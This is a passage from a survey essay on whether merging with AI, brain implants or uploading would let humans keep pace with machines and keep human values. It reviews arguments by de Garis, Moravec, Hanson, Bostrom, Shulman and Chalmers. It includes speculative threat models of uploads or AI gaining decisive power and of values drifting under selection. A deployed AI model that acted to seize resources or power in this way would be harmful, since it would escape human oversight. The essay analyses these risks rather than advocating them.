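According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, de Garis considered merging pointless. In the 2001 draft, at least, he made the narrower claim that there was "not much point making a distinction" between artilects and advanced hybrids. He thought the distinction would be useful during a transition, while artilects were still small and the two parts of a hybrid might contribute about equally.

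An illustrative calculation shows how long such a transition might last. Suppose the brain and the machine part start with equal capacity, the brain stays as it is, and the machine part doubles every year. After ten years the machine part has 1,024 times the brain's capacity, so the brain supplies about 0.1 per cent of the whole. After twenty years it supplies about one millionth. The table gives the same calculation for slower growth, including Hawking's doubling time of 18 months.

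| Time the machine part takes to double | Brain's share after 10 years | Brain's share after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 18 months | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 years | 3% | 0.1% |
| 5 years | 20% | 6% |

De Garis's argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff, because slower growth would only postpone the outcome. For the most part, he didn't expect a hard takeoff. He thought decades would pass between the first signs of artilect intelligence and explosive growth, although elsewhere in the draft an artilect goes from human level to genius in an hour. His argument does depend on the machine part continuing to grow while the brain stays roughly the same size.

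The weakness in de Garis's argument is that it considers only hardware. In *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, he estimated that a brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second. He said that the best supercomputers were already close to that rate and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". By the same reasoning, a grain of sugar with a trillion times the capacity of a brain would not displace a person's own thinking if it had no useful program to run. De Garis expected neuroscience to supply the missing knowledge eventually. Until then, the brain could do most of a hybrid's thinking despite having only a tiny share of the hybrid's capacity.

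A small part can also govern a large one. Kurzweil gave an example in his reply to Hawking, though he used it to make a different point. Without its repetitions, the human genome is about 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word, yet it specifies how to grow a brain millions of times more complex. A brain that supplied a millionth of a hybrid's capacity might likewise decide what the rest was for. But it would need a way to impose its decisions on the machine part, and Kurzweil's reply does not describe one.

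Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the strength of de Garis's argument depended on what people added to their brains. In principle, engineers could build a prosthesis that used the brain's basic architecture and integrated with it gradually, and its owner might remain roughly human. The biological share might then matter very little. Most adults learned only a tiny share of their vocabulary before the age of three, but the rest is still theirs because it grew in the same mind. But people could also connect their brains to programs that work nothing like a brain, and these might substantially change how the original brain worked, even though the figures in the table would be the same in both cases.

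The makers of a brain-like prosthesis would have to understand the brain's architecture well enough to extend it, and they would have to reject any design that performed better but did not fit it. People building AI from scratch would face neither constraint. So a brain-like prosthesis is a good answer to the charge that a hybrid is just an AI with a human face, but these constraints make it harder for the hybrid to keep up with such AI.

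De Garis also objected that merging could prevent the conflict only if all of humanity did it at the same rate, which he thought was obviously not going to happen. He expected most mothers to be repelled by the idea of modifying their babies. He thought people who stayed unmodified would fear hybrids as much as machines, and perhaps be more paranoid about them, since a hybrid is hard to recognise at a distance. By 2008 he counted would-be hybrids as a third camp, but he still wrote that to the opponents of AI in his scenario "there is little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect". His forecast of a war is much more speculative than his point about unequal rates.

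### When the brain sets the pace

Even if the brain supplied almost none of a hybrid's capacity, it could still account for almost all of the time the hybrid took to think. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that people whose brains were still partly biological would be "bottlenecked by the speed of the biological component".

The brain could severely limit a hybrid's speed. Suppose a person working alone needs 100 hours for a task whose steps all take equally long. The person then acquires a machine part that does 95 per cent of the steps, but the other 5 per cent must still pass through the brain and take 5 hours as before. If the machine is ten times as fast as the brain, its steps take 9.5 hours and the whole task takes 14.5 hours, so the hybrid is about seven times as fast as the unaided person. If the machine is a thousand times as fast, the task takes 5.1 hours. Even if the machine takes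 no time at all, the task still takes 5 hours, so the hybrid can never be more than 20 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The maximum gain is one divided by the fraction of the work that stays slow.

An AI with no biological part has no such limit. De Garis expected an artilect to be at least a million times as fast as a brain. If an AI did every step at that speed, it would finish in about a third of a second, and the hybrid would take about 50,000 times as long. Taking on many tasks at once would not help the hybrid, because the same brain would have to spend five hours on each.

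Sending fewer steps through the brain would raise the limit, to 100 if 1 per cent of the steps passed through it and to 10,000 if 0.01 per cent did. But each reduction leaves more of the thinking to the machine and brings the hybrid closer to the pure AI that de Garis said it would become. To keep the brain involved and still keep up with AI, people would have to find a few steps that take little time but matter a great deal. Choosing the goal is the best candidate. But a person can choose a goal for an AI without merging with it, and whether merged or not, would have the same trouble making sure that the AI pursued it faithfully.

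The gap may be much smaller in practice, because tasks can also involve waiting that no amount of intelligence can shorten, such as waiting for a bacterial culture to grow or a factory's foundations to be poured. Suppose the task includes another 5 hours of such waiting. The pure AI would then need about 5 hours and the hybrid about 10, so the hybrid would take twice as long rather than 50,000 times as long. Hybrids would have the most trouble keeping up in work that consists almost entirely of thinking. Improving AI software may be largely work of this kind, although researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

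### Moravec's diver among dolphins

Uploading would remove the slow tissue entirely, so an upload could run as fast as its hardware allowed. Moravec had earlier proposed mind transfer as a way for people to keep up with robots, but by 1992 he had concluded that it was not enough.

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe is a computer network. Programs that once played chess or did mathematics or engineering have become at least as clever as people, and run alongside uploaded humans. Both trade their work for memory and computing time. Those that produce too little to cover their needs shrink and disappear, or merge with other ventures.

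Uploaded humans would need more computing resources than AIs in this economy. Moravec inferred that a human mind always needs at least the illusion of a body, because people in sensory-deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that a brain's contents would fit into less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that a simulated body and its surroundings might take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without that simulation, just as a chess program works with a compact mathematical description of the position and doesn't simulate the wooden pieces or the opponent's stare.

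The upload also has to translate everything it deals with into something it could see or touch. Other programs might appear to it as animals or demons, data as books or treasure chests, and accounting entries as gold coins. It must turn these pictures back into abstractions before it can reason about them. Moravec compared such a mind to a diver in heavy gear "plodding along" while acrobatic dolphins swim around it.

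Moravec expected uploads to economise in stages. They would first replace the body simulation, and the parts of the mind that interpret sense data, with simpler programs that supplied only the details a person notices. They would still be at a disadvantage, so they might buy programs from the AIs to replace some of their innermost mental processes, and keep doing so until nothing of the original way of thinking remained. He thought the resulting mind might be wonderful, but it would no longer be human in any sense. A few uploads might stay as they were by selling human-flavoured art.

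Moravec's argument depends on competition, not on any particular growth rate. Every mind has to support itself, and its rivals can use any design they like. His uploads have no brain tissue to limit them, but they are still at a disadvantage because an accurate copy of a brain reproduces the brain's design.

The first stage of Moravec's account is more convincing than the second. By his figures, nearly all the extra computation goes to simulating the body and its surroundings. An upload could avoid most of that by simulating only what it notices, and it would still have a recognisably human mind. It might then have to replace its inner processes too, depending on how far it still trailed the AIs, but Moravec does not estimate that gap.

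It would also depend on how harsh the competition was. A thousandfold cost is about ten doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubled every year, an upload with a full simulated body would stay about ten years behind an AI that spent the same amount. This would be ruinous if AIs bid up the price of computing until nobody had anything to spare. An upload with savings or legal protection could tolerate the lag.

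Sotala and Yampolskiy gave another reason to expect uploads to lag behind AI built from scratch. Programmers have to keep an AI's software easy to modify to manage the project, but human brains did not evolve to be easy to modify. Uploads could test changes on copies of themselves and restore the originals if a change went wrong, but they might find few changes that brought drastic improvement. They concluded that uploading might give other approaches more time but would not be a lasting solution by itself.

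This contrast is weaker when nobody writes the AI by hand, as the survey acknowledges in a footnote. De Garis evolved his artificial brains by having a computer vary the circuits and keep the ones that worked. He admitted that anyone who builds brains this way cannot hope to fully understand them. Such an AI might be nearly as hard to redesign as a copied brain, though it still wouldn't need a body.

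### The bird and the Boeing 747

Even if uploads or hybrids could compete once they existed, people might not be able to make them in time. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, illustrated this with an analogy to flight. As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, working out the principles of flight and building a Boeing 747 is much easier than upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy throughout. Similarly, discovering the basic principles of intelligence and building an AI may be much easier than uploading existing minds.

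Much of the difficulty comes from having to keep the bird healthy. Aircraft designers can scrap a prototype and try a different wing, and they can leave out whatever a bird needs for digesting food or laying eggs. Someone improving a living person's brain has to start with the brain as it is, and every intermediate version has to be one the person can live with. A failed experiment on a brain may injure somebody, whereas one on software wastes some computing time. Researchers would therefore have to test brain improvements more slowly than software improvements, even if they thought of both equally fast. Yudkowsky's analogy would hold even for a brain with very fast neurons if it was hard to alter safely.

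The analogy is about which kind of mind is easier to make, so it leaves open how quickly AI would improve afterwards. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that each improvement makes AI better at finding the next one, but that researchers and AIs find the easiest improvements first, so the returns may diminish. They said the rate was hard to estimate but gave reasons to expect a high one. If software was the main obstacle, as they believed, computers would keep getting cheaper while people looked for the right program, and there would be plenty of hardware to run many fast copies once somebody found it. They also described humans as "the first and possibly dumbest species" capable of a technological civilization, which suggests that much more intelligent minds are possible.

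If they were right, a small head start for AI built from scratch could be decisive, because enhanced humans would have very little time to catch up. But if returns diminish quickly, an AI that arrived ten years earlier might gain only a modest lead, and slower methods of enhancing people would still be worthwhile.

Sotala and Yampolskiy offer a competing analogy. Someone who knows nothing about architecture but wants a sturdy house may find it easier to copy an existing house than to design one that won't collapse. Copying a mind could likewise be easier than designing one, since nobody in 2008 knew how to write a program with general human intelligence, but there were billions of working brains to copy. There was already a separate dispute over whether anyone could copy a brain before someone built AI from scratch.

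A copied house is no bigger than the original, so the analogy supports whole brain emulation, which copies a brain, but gives little support to implants, which have to extend one. An emulation would also start with ordinary human abilities. Its operators could improve on these in some ways without understanding how it worked, for instance by running it on faster computers or making many copies. To give it abilities that no human has ever had, they would have to change its design, which would be like upgrading the bird, though they could at least restore the emulation from a backup.

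Neither analogy covers people who build something by trial and error, without understanding or copying it. De Garis's evolved circuits were one example, and machine learning is another. If enough trial and error can produce general intelligence, people can build AI from scratch without a theory of intelligence comparable to the aircraft designer's theory of flight. Ignorance about how minds work would then no longer favor copying brains.

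Yudkowsky's analogy doesn't exclude augmentation in which people gain new powers by using machines that remain outside them. A defender of merger might point out that people never had to become birds in order to fly, and that a pilot in a 747 can go much further than a bird. But a 747 has no goals of its own, and its pilot understands well enough what it will do. A person using an AI far more capable than themselves might not be able to count on either.

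## 2004–2019: Whether merged or uploaded minds would keep human values

Suppose implants or brain scans arrive in time, and the most capable minds on Earth all began as human beings. Kurzweil thought such AI would reflect our values "because it will be us", and Chalmers expected it to start with our basic values. But people would go on upgrading, copying and editing these minds, and human values would have to survive those changes too.

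Chalmers preferred integration partly because he found fault with the alternatives. He thought extinction needed no discussion. Isolation, in which people and the greater minds live apart, perhaps in separate virtual worlds, seemed to him like a society shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority could make human lives much less significant, and it might not be workable, because the artificial minds would almost certainly run vastly faster than ours. He thought inferiority might be more attractive if those minds valued our happiness above all else, but he would still rather be their peer.

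He wrote that to match nonbiological systems in the long run, people will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". They would then be software, and most of the reasons to doubt that their values would last come from software being far easier to copy and alter than a brain.

### The contract lawyer's copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) considered what might happen to a society if people learned to copy brains before they could write human-level AI, so that the economy still needed human minds. He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and gets an offer from someone who will pay to copy her. The copy would start with few possessions, and perhaps with a debt for its own computer, but it could earn a lawyer's wage. If she thinks such a life would be worth living, she agrees. She has the same reason to agree to each further copy,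 until competition pushes lawyers' wages down to the lowest she would accept. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work, and copies of her come to make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

In Hanson's scenario, the values of a profession change because one person's copies fill it, not because anyone changes their mind. Hanson expected the uploads who came to dominate to be capable people who valued life even when it was hard and spent little on anything that didn't make them more productive. They would see the deletion of a copy as not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Few would have children, because children would cost a great deal and take years to learn what an adult copy already knew. Investors would speed up the process by lending to people with "the most extreme and pliable values", since those people would be the most likely to repay.

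To see how quickly this kind of selection can work, suppose that one upload in 100 has some trait, such as indifference to deletion, and that in each round of copying, uploads with the trait leave 10 per cent more successors per upload than those without it. After *n* rounds there are 1.1ⁿ uploads with the trait for every 99 without it, so those with the trait make up 1.1ⁿ ÷ (1.1ⁿ + 99) of the population.

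| Rounds of copying | Share with the trait | Time if a round takes 25 years | Time if a round takes a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 25 | 10% | 625 years | 6 months |
| 50 | 54% | 1,250 years | 1 year |
| 75 | 93% | 1,875 years | 17 months |
| 100 | 99.3% | 2,500 years | 2 years |

How rare the trait is at first makes surprisingly little difference. It would reach half the population after 49 rounds if one upload in 100 had it, and after 145 if only one in a million did. The length of a round matters much more. Twenty-five years is roughly a human generation, and Hanson thought human evolution had become too slow to keep up with a changing world, but copying would let it catch up.

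The calculation assumes that every copy is perfect and that the advantage never changes. Real labour markets would be messier, and a trait that helps in contract law might be a handicap in another trade. But assuming perfect copying favours the merger objection. Every upload keeps exactly the values it started with, so the value claim is true of each of them, yet the values of the population still change almost completely.

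Selection could also favour people who steal uploads or the hardware they run on. Hanson worried that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that someone who seized an upload's hardware could immediately replace the upload with a mind loyal to the attacker.

Hanson did not consider this a catastrophe. He expected total wealth to rise, so that ordinary people who owned shares could stop working and still get richer. He compared uploads who chose to make many poor copies to parents who choose children over leisure. If governments had to intervene, he wanted them to tax uploads rather than ban them. He also wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people, because violence is more common between groups that live apart. Even if he was right about the economy, most of its inhabitants would have the values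 of a few unusual people.

### Minds that rent their skills

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered the possibility that competition might leave nobody for whom anything could be good or bad, which would be worse than a change in values. He was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more worthwhile forms of life and will continue to do so. He thought there was no strong reason either to expect his scenarios or to rule them out.

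In the first scenario, engineers learn to isolate faculties of uploaded minds and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they are more productive. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts stops doing its own and buys time on an arithmetic module. Next it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it hires an executive module, which scans its goals and makes its personal decisions for it. Some uploads would rather do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that don't. The economy may end up as what Bostrom called "an uninhabited society", containing structures far more intricate than anything alive today, none of them conscious.

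The executive modules in this society might still serve goals copied from a human mind, and those goals might be indistinguishable from the original person's. Human values would have survived in that sense, but no one would be there to enjoy the results. A merger advocate who says that human values will govern the future presumably also wants someone to experience that future.

The scenario depends on minds being divisible into modules that other minds can use. Bostrom considered that a mathematics module might work properly only with the language module it developed with, and that both might need a particular executive module, so the most efficient unit could be about the size of a human mind. He saw no compelling reason to count on this, since human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons. The scenario also depends on the modules not being conscious, which is harder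 to judge because nobody knows how much of a brain consciousness requires.

Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists our inability to become "mindless outsourcers" among the limits that technology may remove. People have kept most of their mental faculties until now because they had no choice, so their history is weak evidence that uploads would keep theirs once they could rent replacements.

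In Bostrom's second scenario the uploads remain conscious but do nothing except work, perhaps on "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humour, friendship, sport and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or came with traits that did, but they might not help an upload. Uploads might still dance and write poetry to show their abilities, as a peacock does with its tail. The tail is a burden that only a fit peacock can carry, so it is a reliable sign of fitness. Bostrom was sceptical, because much display serves sexual selection and uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads could also prove their abilities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as a loan applicant today shows a lender bank statements rather than an expensive watch.

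In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns against judging whether these workers would be miserable by imagining how you would feel if you had to work constantly and never saw your family again. An upload whose ancestors were repeatedly selected for willingness to work might be quite content. That would be much better than misery, but the friendships and jokes would still be lost.

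Bostrom also distinguished two ways that minds which keep their consciousness and hobbies could lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die, or they might live on as a shrinking share of a growing population. In the calculation above, uploads without the trait fall to 0.7 per cent of the total, but there could still be as many of them as before. He doubted that such a small minority could protect its property for long. Even if it could, he thought the outcome would be a disaster, because the rest of the universe's resources would go to minds that made nothing worthwhile with them.

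Bostrom did not think anyone could prevent ruthlessly efficient minds from arising, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. But a society could change which minds do well, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their own faculties. In the worked example, a tax that cut the copying of uploads with the trait by about 9 per cent would cancel their advantage. However, a country that taxed efficiency would fall behind one that did not. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could carry out such a policy. This could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers or a benevolent superintelligent machine. The last of these would bring back the problem of machine goals that merging was supposed to remove.

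### Copies that accept deletion

Carl Shulman examined one of Hanson's traits more closely in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He argued that emulations willing to die for a shared purpose would be far more productive than those that wanted to live. People work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. An employer could therefore save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for every short task and delete each copy when it finished. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that took less than about an hour. The employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best student and delete the others.

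An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape such an arrangement, but a group of related emulations that cared only about the group's aims would accept it. Shulman called such a group a superorganism. If wages had already fallen to the cost of renting a computer, as Hanson predicted, even a modest productivity advantage would let the superorganism outbid everyone else for hardware.

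Shulman's example of a war shows how dangerous this one change could be. Either of two powers could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, which gives them a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would lose copies that it could soon replace, using hardware built from the spoils. Its members might have come from decent people and might differ from them only in how they regarded their own deaths.

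The same methods could keep values from drifting. The group's founders could test one saved mind exhaustively, run as many copies as they liked and delete each copy before its experiences could change it. Shulman imagined a police force or civil service of billions with identical loyalties, which could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Emulation may therefore preserve somebody's values very well, which makes it extremely important whose mind people copy first. He advised selecting, testing and cultivating the early emulations carefully, before competition could act on them.

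Hanson replied in his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs* that keeping values the same would mean giving up a lot, and that people can cooperate without shared values. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that kept going back to the same saved state would lose much of this learning. Property rights and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman described. A copy could agree in advance that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it, just as farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not feed them. Hanson expected some selection for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than a superorganism would need.

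His reply is a good reason to doubt that a few superorganisms would take over the world, but it is less reassuring about whether uploads would keep human values. An employer choosing between two equally skilled uploads would still prefer to copy the one that would not make trouble at the end of its contract.

### Replacing Dave, 1 per cent at a time

Upgrading changes an existing mind rather than changing which minds exist, as selection does. Anyone considering an upgrade will therefore want to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers thought they would if the change was gradual.

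Chalmers began with consciousness. Suppose that artificial circuits replace Dave's neurons one at a time, and each does exactly what its neuron did, so Dave behaves as he always has. His consciousness could disappear suddenly, fade or stay as it was. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would take him from full consciousness to none. If it faded, at some stage Dave would have lost, say, all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers found both very hard to believe, so he concluded that Dave's consciousness would most plausibly stay as it was.

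He then asked whether the result would still be Dave. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and it is hard to see how any later month's change could make him someone else. But if each month's patient is the same person as the previous month's, the patient after 100 months is Dave. One could object that survival comes in degrees and that Dave has been slowly dying. Chalmers answered that by that reasoning we may all be slowly dying already, because our brains replace their own matter over the years.

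Chalmers was much less sure that a person would survive destructive scanning. If a scanner made a digital Dave and left the original unharmed, most people would say that the original was Dave and the upload was a copy. It is not obvious why destroying the original should make the copy Dave. Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a teleporter destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate out of new matter. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent of 931 professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that the traveller dies.

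Schneider argued for pessimism in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), an excerpt from her book *Artificial You*. She was answering Kurzweil and other transhumanists who believe that a person is essentially a pattern, which could continue in another material. Her example is Jake Sullivan, from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, who has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer him into an android. After the scan, he is still lying there with his tumour. The android has the same pattern, but only one of them can be Jake, so the pattern cannot be enough. She suggests that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, which only the original Jake does.

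Schneider thought this condition would rule out every kind of uploading as a way to survive. It is certainly a problem for scanning and copying, but Dave seems to meet it if his new circuits go into his skull one at a time. Her other worry applies to him more directly. In *The Future of the Mind* (January 2019), she described someone who adds a chip for working memory, years later adds another to connect with the internet, and keeps going, and she asked, "At what point will you even be you?"

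These chips are meant to change how the mind works, whereas Chalmers's argument relies on circuits that do exactly what the neurons did. Faithful circuits might run faster, but to become superintelligent Dave would need parts that did more than neurons do, and his beliefs, abilities and desires could then all change from month to month. Chalmers has a good argument that replacing a brain need not kill anyone, but it doesn't show that people can enhance themselves without limit and survive. Schneider's *Future Minds* (2008) concludes that radical enhancement "does not really enhance you", because somebody else gets the benefit.

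Sotala and Yampolskiy argue in a footnote that, for safety, it largely does not matter whether uploads are conscious or are the same individuals as the people whose brains they came from. Uploads who protected people from dangerous AI would be useful either way. On this view, an upload who was a different person from the original but had the same values would be just as safe.

The reverse is more worrying, because Dave could survive but lose his values. If A is B and B is C, then A is C, but small differences between similar things can add up along a chain. If each of 100 monthly upgrades preserved 99 per cent of what Dave cared about the month before, he would end up with about 37 per cent of his original values (0.99¹⁰⁰). Dave could therefore become dangerous even if Chalmers is completely right about identity.

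What people believe about identity affects safety indirectly. Those who think uploading is death will refuse it, and will then have to share the world with minds much more powerful than their own. Employers will want to copy people who think a deleted copy has lost only an afternoon. Consciousness also matters, because unconscious uploads might protect humanity very well, but if they replaced it, the result would be Bostrom's uninhabited society.

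### Where a human mind starts and where it could end

Defenders of merger can reasonably ask why anyone expects values to stay the same. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Hanson's observation that older and younger generations have often had conflicting values, and they allow that a civilization of uploads might enjoy very different things from us without anything having gone wrong. Many people in 1700 would have been appalled by how we live now, but most of us do not conclude that they should have stopped us from being born.

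But human generations differ within limits. Children have much the same brains as their parents, so almost every generation has cared about company, play and its children. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that people are not blank slates. Most cult members eventually leave, and large attempts at social engineering meet resistance even in dictatorships. An upload that could edit its own mind would not have this protection. The changes Bostrom feared are also much larger than the differences between grandparents and grandchildren, since they would remove things that people in nearly every age have lived for.

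Starting from a human mind still has great advantages. Nobody would have to put human values into an upload, and friends and colleagues could talk to it and compare it with the person they knew. Chalmers admitted that human-based AI would inherit our faults, but he thought we understood those faults well. His first maxim for getting through the transition was to build human-based AI first if possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered uploading the most promising way to enhance people. They suggested that a trustworthy group of uploaded researchers, running much faster than everyone else, could gain a lot of extra time to work on making AI safe. They also thought the evolutionary pressures might be milder than they seem, but warned that uploads could be untrustworthy even without those pressures.

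Chalmers did not think that good values in the first enhanced minds would guarantee good values in later superintelligences. In a crisis, for example, a mind might have to create a more powerful successor without time to get the successor's values right. He wrote that if the successor valued scientific progress and was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run.

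The orthogonality thesis also applies to these later minds. An upload's human origin determines its initial goals, but if people can then change those goals gradually without making it less intelligent, it could in principle end up with almost any goals. Kant's view wouldn't strengthen the claim that uploads would keep human values, because a sufficiently rational upload might reject those values as readily as the sand-counter might reject its goal.

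Selection does not depend on a mind's origins either. In a January 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the same analysis to any intelligent software that people could copy cheaply. Whatever such minds care about, those that gather more resources can pay for more copies. Selection could therefore produce much the same drive to acquire resources that Omohundro and Bostrom expected from a machine reasoning about its goals, even in the descendants of people who had never been especially greedy.

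Merger advocates can still appeal to descent, as in the comparison with four-limbed mammals, because descent makes some outcomes much more likely than others. But whales also descend from four-legged animals, and they lost their hind legs after moving into the sea, where legs were no longer much use.

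## 2008–2026: Whether brain emulation could arrive before AI built from scratch

Selection among uploads matters only if people can make uploads. Uploading is also the kind of merger most likely to keep pace with machines, because an upload has no slow brain tissue and so the bottleneck argument does not apply to it. Hanson calculated that an upload in a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall could think and move about 260 times as fast as a person. If people learned to copy brains before they learned to build comparable AI, the first minds of this kind would be human, and the merger forecast could come true. In 1994 Hanson thought this scenario "rather likely".

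### Copying a program nobody understands

Hanson's essay starts from the possibility that AI is very hard to build. The brain is one of the most complex systems known, so designing its equal might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Hardware was improving steadily, so computers might match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence.

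Uploading offered a way round this. Neuroscientists would learn how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, changes state in response to its inputs. They would then take one brain apart and record the state of every unit and the connections between them. Hanson compared the procedure to "porting" software, or moving a program to a different kind of computer. A programmer who knows the language can port a program without understanding how it works. He thought a good enough model of each unit must exist, because physics and chemistry limit what a unit can respond to and brains keep working after small disturbances. He admitted the model might be hard to find.

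In this world people might surround their brains with software agents and other aids, but the aids would achieve far less "without that brain inside". Nobody would understand minds well enough to redesign them, so each new upload would have ordinary human motives. This scenario gives merger advocates almost everything they need, but it requires that building AI from scratch be hard and that copying a brain be easier. The porting comparison takes the second condition for granted, since it assumes that engineers already know the language the brain is written in.

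Hanson, who calls an emulation an "em", later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Emulations also arrive before comparable AI in the book, which mostly describes the society they would form. *Book Review* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says his standard reaction to Hanson's research is "No way! Impossible!" and that he then thinks about it for years.

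### The Oxford roadmap

After a two-day workshop in May 2007 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where they both worked, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) what engineers would have to do to emulate a brain. They thought emulation had an advantage over AI as a research goal because it was well defined and apparently achievable by extending existing technology. Nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

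Their plan has three stages. The first is to slice a dead brain and image it under a microscope, much as Chalmers described. The thinnest nerve fibres may be only 50 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

The second stage turns the images into a model. Software lines up the slices, traces each cell from one slice to the next and finds the synapses. It must also infer each cell's type and behavior from its appearance alone. In the third stage, a computer runs the model along with a simulated body and surroundings.

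Moravec had guessed that the simulated body and surroundings might take a thousand times as much memory as the mind itself. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that surroundings convincing enough for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, less than a thousandth of the processing power their simplest suitable brain model needs. If they are right, having simulated bodies would add little to the processing power uploads need, although uploads would still have a design that evolved for neurons.

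The computing power needed to emulate the brain itself depends on how detailed the model must be. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from functional modules down to quantum interactions. An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6, although two participants thought early emulations might have to go down to levels 8 or 9.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Memory in terabytes | Earliest year $1 million buys the processing power |
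| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Neurons firing, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044–2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 100 million | 2052–2100 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111–2201 |

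At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments. Each compartment takes about 1,000 calculations per step, at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² calculations a second. That is a thousand times Kurzweil's figure for uploading a particular person. The earlier date in each range assumes that computing power per dollar grows as fast as it did for supercomputers, and the later date assumes the slower trend for ordinary computers. A project with $1 billion to spend could start 11 to 19 years sooner, which puts a level 5 model between about 2022 and 2049. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 was detailed enough.

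These are dates for hardware, which is useful only if an emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail. Programmers can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits and ignoring its electric currents, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without tracking the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that brains are like computers in having a level below which details can be ignored, and said that emulation would be infeasible if they had none.

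They proposed to find out by emulating a worm first, then an insect or a snail, then a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. Researchers could train a snail before scanning it and then check whether its emulation remembered the training, which is a much stricter test than checking whether the emulation behaves like snails in general.

The roadmap also considered which of the three technologies might mature last. If computing power came last, emulated mice and monkeys would appear years before emulated people, and society would have time to prepare. If scanning resolution or a good model of the neuron came last, researchers could go from emulating simple animals to emulating people quite suddenly. Bostrom later suggested that abrupt progress was more likely in AI than in emulation. In *Superintelligence 27*, her notes on his 2014 book, Katja Grace (2015) was not convinced that emulation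 would bring the slower transition.

### Koene's conservative route

Randal Koene, of the company Halcyon Molecular and the organisation carboncopies.org, wanted uploading to come first because he thought it was safer. In *Embracing competitive developments* (2011), he called emulation "the most conservative approach" to making minds that can run on something other than a brain, because it re-creates operations that already produce a working mind. Researchers would have access to every one of those operations, so they could make small, tentative changes, even to what the mind finds rewarding, and check each time that it still behaved like something that wanted to survive.

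Koene was pessimistic about AI built from scratch. He feared that a mind able to rewrite its own rewards could lose any fixed purpose, and would then become passive, destroy itself or lose out to rivals with simpler drives. For this reason, he suspected that truly general superintelligent AI might be impossible. He also thought it was unrealistic to expect the whole world to cooperate on a "friendly" AI that nobody knew how to build, and contradictory to expect a machine to keep learning and adapting but never change its goal. People already live among other minds of roughly equal power, and he hoped uploads would preserve this balance.

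Omohundro's chess robot is a fairly good answer to the supposed contradiction, because it can learn new openings all its life and still have a reason to protect its goal. Koene's worry about minds that rewrite their rewards also applies to uploads, and he conceded that human intelligence might be so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger it. His remaining point is that people who start with a working mind can proceed cautiously, but they would have little time for caution if someone else was about to finish an AI.

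### What AI could take from brain research

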